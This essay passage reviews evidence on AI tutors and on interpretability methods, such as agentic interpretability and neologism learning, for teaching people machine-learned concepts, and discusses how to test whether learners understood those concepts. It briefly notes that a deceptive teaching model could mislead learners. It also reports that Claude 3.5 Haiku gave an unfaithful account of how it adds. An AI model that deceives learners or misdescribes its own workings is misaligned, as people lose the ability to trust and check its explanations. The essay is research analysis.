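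Results from ordinary schools are smaller. *One Click Away* (2026) describes a two-year experiment with Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy. Assigning pupils to it raised their mathematics achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as Khan Academy practice without AI. The effect in Kestin's trial was at least nine times as large, but his test covered a single lesson, so the two results aren't really comparable.

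The Khanmigo pupils hardly used the tutor, even though it was always available. Although 96% tried it, the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

Other trials compared AI with human teachers. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (2026) combined four studies of surgical training, with 268 participants. Experts rated the technique of trainees with AI tutors 0.20 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39), but the review rates this evidence as low certainty. These trainees also reported more mental effort on things other than the task. In *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* (2026), one trial found better performance with the AI tutor and another found no significant difference.

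In a trial by Google and Eedi Labs, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 received mathematics tutoring by chat. Human tutors reviewed the AI's replies and could edit them before pupils saw them, according to Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*. A reader commenting on Eedi's newsletter points out that the AI's effect could plausibly be anywhere from −1.5 to +12.4 percentage points, with a 93.6% probability that it is positive.

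Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* reports substantial gains in all four recent trials it summarises. These results suggest that a well-designed AI tutor can sometimes teach as well as a good human teacher. But in all these trials, people had already done the hardest part, which is understanding the concept and how students get it wrong. Kestin knew what to tell students who got stuck on surface tension, and Eedi's tutors could recognise a bad reply. The language models had presumably also been trained on many explanations of the same topics. Nobody has a list of the mistakes people make when they learn a concept from AlphaZero, and if no person understands the concept, a tutor's explanation of it can't be checked.

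The trials therefore support one part of the reply to the worry about speed. Once one person can explain a machine-learned concept, AI tutors might quickly teach it to thousands of others. But the trials provide no evidence that a model could be the first to explain it.

### Agentic interpretability

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want models to do the teaching. Most interpretability research treats a network as an object to inspect. In agentic interpretability, the model actively helps a person understand it through conversation. It tracks what the person knows and where they are confused, and uses this to decide what to explain next, while the person builds up a picture of how the model works.

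One of their examples is an imagined version of AlphaZero that can talk, and so can give a player help that the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves did not have. It asks questions and learns that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then introduces a new concept under a made-up name, super_chess_37, designs puzzles for it, and explains it in small steps while the player asks questions. The puzzles should be slightly too hard for the player to solve alone but possible with guidance, an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky.

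The paper proposes a method but reports no experiments. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models have little understanding of why they do well or badly, and compare them to native speakers, who produce correct sentences but struggle to state the rules of grammar. They suggest that the person and the model work out the rule together. The person poses hypothetical cases, the model responds to each, and both look for a pattern. Linguists do much the same when they ask native speakers which sentences sound right, so the method is quite plausible. The person would still do a large part of the discovering.

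Using AI as the teacher is riskier than microscope AI, in which people inspect a model that never acts. A model that teaches controls what each learner hears and in what order, and a deceptive one could use that position to mislead people. Kim and colleagues accept this, and they think direct inspection may be better where safety is at stake. They also suggest combining the two approaches in "open-model surgery", in which researchers would change something inside the model while talking to it, and compare its account of the effect with what they know they did.

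### New words for machine concepts

A conversation about a concept goes more easily if both sides have a word for it. Hewitt and colleagues, who argued that people need new words for machine concepts, also showed how to make one. A language model first converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They add a new word w with its own embedding E and keep every other number in the model fixed. They then collect requests x that contain the word. Each comes with a response y⁺ that shows the concept and a response y⁻ that doesn't. A computer adjusts E to

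minimise the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

where L is small when the model strongly prefers y⁺ to y⁻. Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

One of their words stood for variety, a human concept. They asked Gemma, a Google model, to guess a number from 1 to 9. Gemma chose 5 and 7 so often that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. Random guessing would reach 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 69% after ten guesses. Gemma's guesses varied much more when the request included the new word.

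Another word was meant to teach people about the model. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the best and worst of them. When they used the word to ask for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused to give a recipe. On average, Gemma scored its "good" answers 3.8 out of 5 and its "not good" ones 3.2. People could learn from this that Gemma often gives refusals its lowest scores, which is useful to know but not a concept foreign to humans.

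Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, took the next step and asked the model what its new words meant. The model had seen only examples of each word, never a definition. To check an answer, they put it into the request in place of the new word and measured how much of the intended change it produced:

score = (result − usual behaviour) / (training examples − usual behaviour)

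For example, one word stood for single-sentence answers. Gemma's usual answers had 42.9 sentences on average, and the training examples had 1.2. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack". A request for "a lack answer" cut the average to 15.8 sentences, so the score is

(15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9) ≈ 65%

The same request also worked on another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and shortened its median answer from 37 sentences to 4. No English speaker would use "lack" to mean "brief". Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms".

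They also asked Gemma open-ended questions about each word and used the answers to write a longer description. The table gives the scores for four of the seven concepts and the average for all seven.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
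| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

### Whether the explanations are faithful

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does. An average score of 83% suggests the long descriptions are mostly faithful, but some details are less reassuring.

The description for wrong answers scored 127%, meaning it produced answers even more wrong than the training examples. Its instructions included replying with a randomly selected word or a random string of characters. The score is probably this high because random text is about as wrong as an answer can get. A description can therefore score well even if it captures a cruder concept than the one the word stands for.

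Gemma also didn't produce the descriptions alone, because the more powerful Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed its answers into a single description. For the word "like", Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini may have based its description on how often Gemma used "like" in those answers, rather than on Gemma's statements about its behaviour. That is a good way to learn about a model, but it doesn't show that the model can explain itself.

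More importantly for human learners, the readers in the test were models. The word "lack" changes what a model does, but a person learns nothing from it. An explanation can also be clear to a person but misdescribe what the model does, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds did. Hewitt and colleagues say that new words don't solve this problem of faithfulness, and they count a word as successful if it lets people communicate something useful. That standard is sensible for controlling a model, but a person could meet it without learning the concept.

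Nearly all the concepts in the follow-up were also human ones, such as flattery. The main exception was a word for responses to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability. Requests with the new word produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% for requests with five examples instead. A new word can thus convey one machine's preference to another, but nobody has shown that a person could learn the preference from it.

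### Explaining is a separate skill

Even a faithful explanation may not be enough to teach a concept. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that nobody can understand anything deeply by passively absorbing it, whether from a book, a video or a personal tutor. Learners have to question ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, which is why mathematics courses set problems. This fits the tutoring trials, in which pupils who could get answers from GPT Base learned less than those with only a textbook.

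Cohn, a mathematician, accepts tutors that make people work, but his argument implies a limit on how much any tutor can speed up learning. Suppose a concept takes 100 hours of a person's own effort. Someone who studies for 2,000 hours a year can learn 20 such concepts in that time, or 40 if a very good tutor halves the hours needed. Running 10,000 tutors at once doesn't raise that number for any one person, but it lets different people learn different concepts, so a field as a whole could keep up with far more than any of its members.

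Cohn also argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. This is a problem for a tutor that waits for questions. In a conversation with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, Patel said that a really good teacher will sometimes tell a student to ask something else, because the student is organising the subject in the wrong way. Patel said that language models can't really do this. Sanderson agreed and thought that they were too eager to please.

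According to Cohn, current models are also much better at solving mathematical problems than at communicating solutions. Their arguments may be correct and contain important new ideas, but they are often messy and full of unnecessary complications. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript had similar faults. Human work often goes through a messy stage too, but Cohn says people try hard not to leave it that way. He adds that mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making one.

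*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which answer the question of how anyone would think of an idea. A proof usually starts with definitions, whereas a motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves, and it can start with a wrong idea and then correct it. At present, such work can look like a luxury. Timothy Gowers spent about half his working time for some five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, and said that Fields Medal winners feel freer to take on such projects.

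Sanderson admits that explanations are harder to judge than proofs, and writes, "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations." This difficulty may be one reason for the gap Cohn describes. A company can train a model to prove theorems by rewarding every proof that Lean accepts, but no program can reliably tell whether an explanation would help a reader. Sanderson suspects that models can tell a mediocre essay from a competent one, but not a competent essay from one that people would want to read.

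Patel said that Andy Matuschak and a collaborator tried to get models to write good flashcards but failed, even with extra training. Patel thinks this is because the writer of a flashcard has to imagine what the reader will be thinking three months later. Sanderson wasn't surprised, since people can use their own minds to imagine someone else's, and a model works in a completely different way.

These complaints are about current models, which Sanderson expects to improve. He used to think explaining would be left to mathematicians once AI could prove theorems. He now expects AI to be better at explaining than most people, and thinks models might learn to work with a student's way of thinking within about five years.

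Until then, people who can explain machine results may be in greater demand. The economist Filipe Campante and his co-authors asked readers of a German newspaper to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. Afterwards, these readers trusted the paper's content less, but they visited it more and were more likely to stay subscribers. Campante expects experts to similarly become more valuable as AI results get harder to follow. News pictures are very different from theorems, but if he is right, there will be a market for good explanations even if universities are slow to reward them.

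### How to detect a simplified substitute

Someone who tries to learn a machine's concept may instead learn a simpler idea that resembles it. To test how well a person has learned the concept, Kim and colleagues suggest showing them new cases and asking them to predict the model's output, such as whether it would rate an answer as good.

A learner can score well on this test by using a simple rule. Suppose a learner concludes that the model rates flowery answers highly, and this rule matches the model's verdict on 90% of ordinary answers. The learner will score 90%, the same as someone who understands the real concept but makes a mistake one time in ten. To tell them apart, researchers should use flowery answers that the model rates badly and plain answers that it rates well, because the rule gets these wrong.

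| Learner | Score on 100 ordinary answers | Score on 100 answers where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the simple rule | 90 | 0 |
| Understands the concept but makes slips | 90 | 90 |
| Guesses | 50 | 50 |

Researchers can ask learners to write down the rule they are using, rather than guess which simple rules people will form. They can then turn that rule into a program and have a computer search for cases where the program and the model disagree. If a long search finds almost none, the learner's rule may be a compact statement of the concept.

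Two different rules can still give the same verdicts, so this test can't prove that the learner's concept is the one the model uses. To show that, researchers would have to change the model, perhaps by strengthening or removing the feature that seems to carry the concept, and ask the learner to predict the new outputs before seeing them. A learner who understands only the model's usual verdicts would have little idea what to expect.

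Learners should take these tests some weeks after the lessons and without the AI, because the Turkish trial showed that results can be misleading while help is available. They should then teach the concept to someone who has never used the model, and that person should take the same tests. A comparison group could study random examples from the model instead, a control that the grandmaster study lacked. None of the tutoring trials did anything like this, because they had no machine-learned concept to teach.

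A simplified substitute may still be worth having. Engineers can safely use classical mechanics as a simplified substitute for relativity because they know at what speeds it becomes inaccurate. With microscope AI, the danger is that people act on a simplified concept without knowing where it stops matching the model. They would learn this from the cases where the learner's rule fails.
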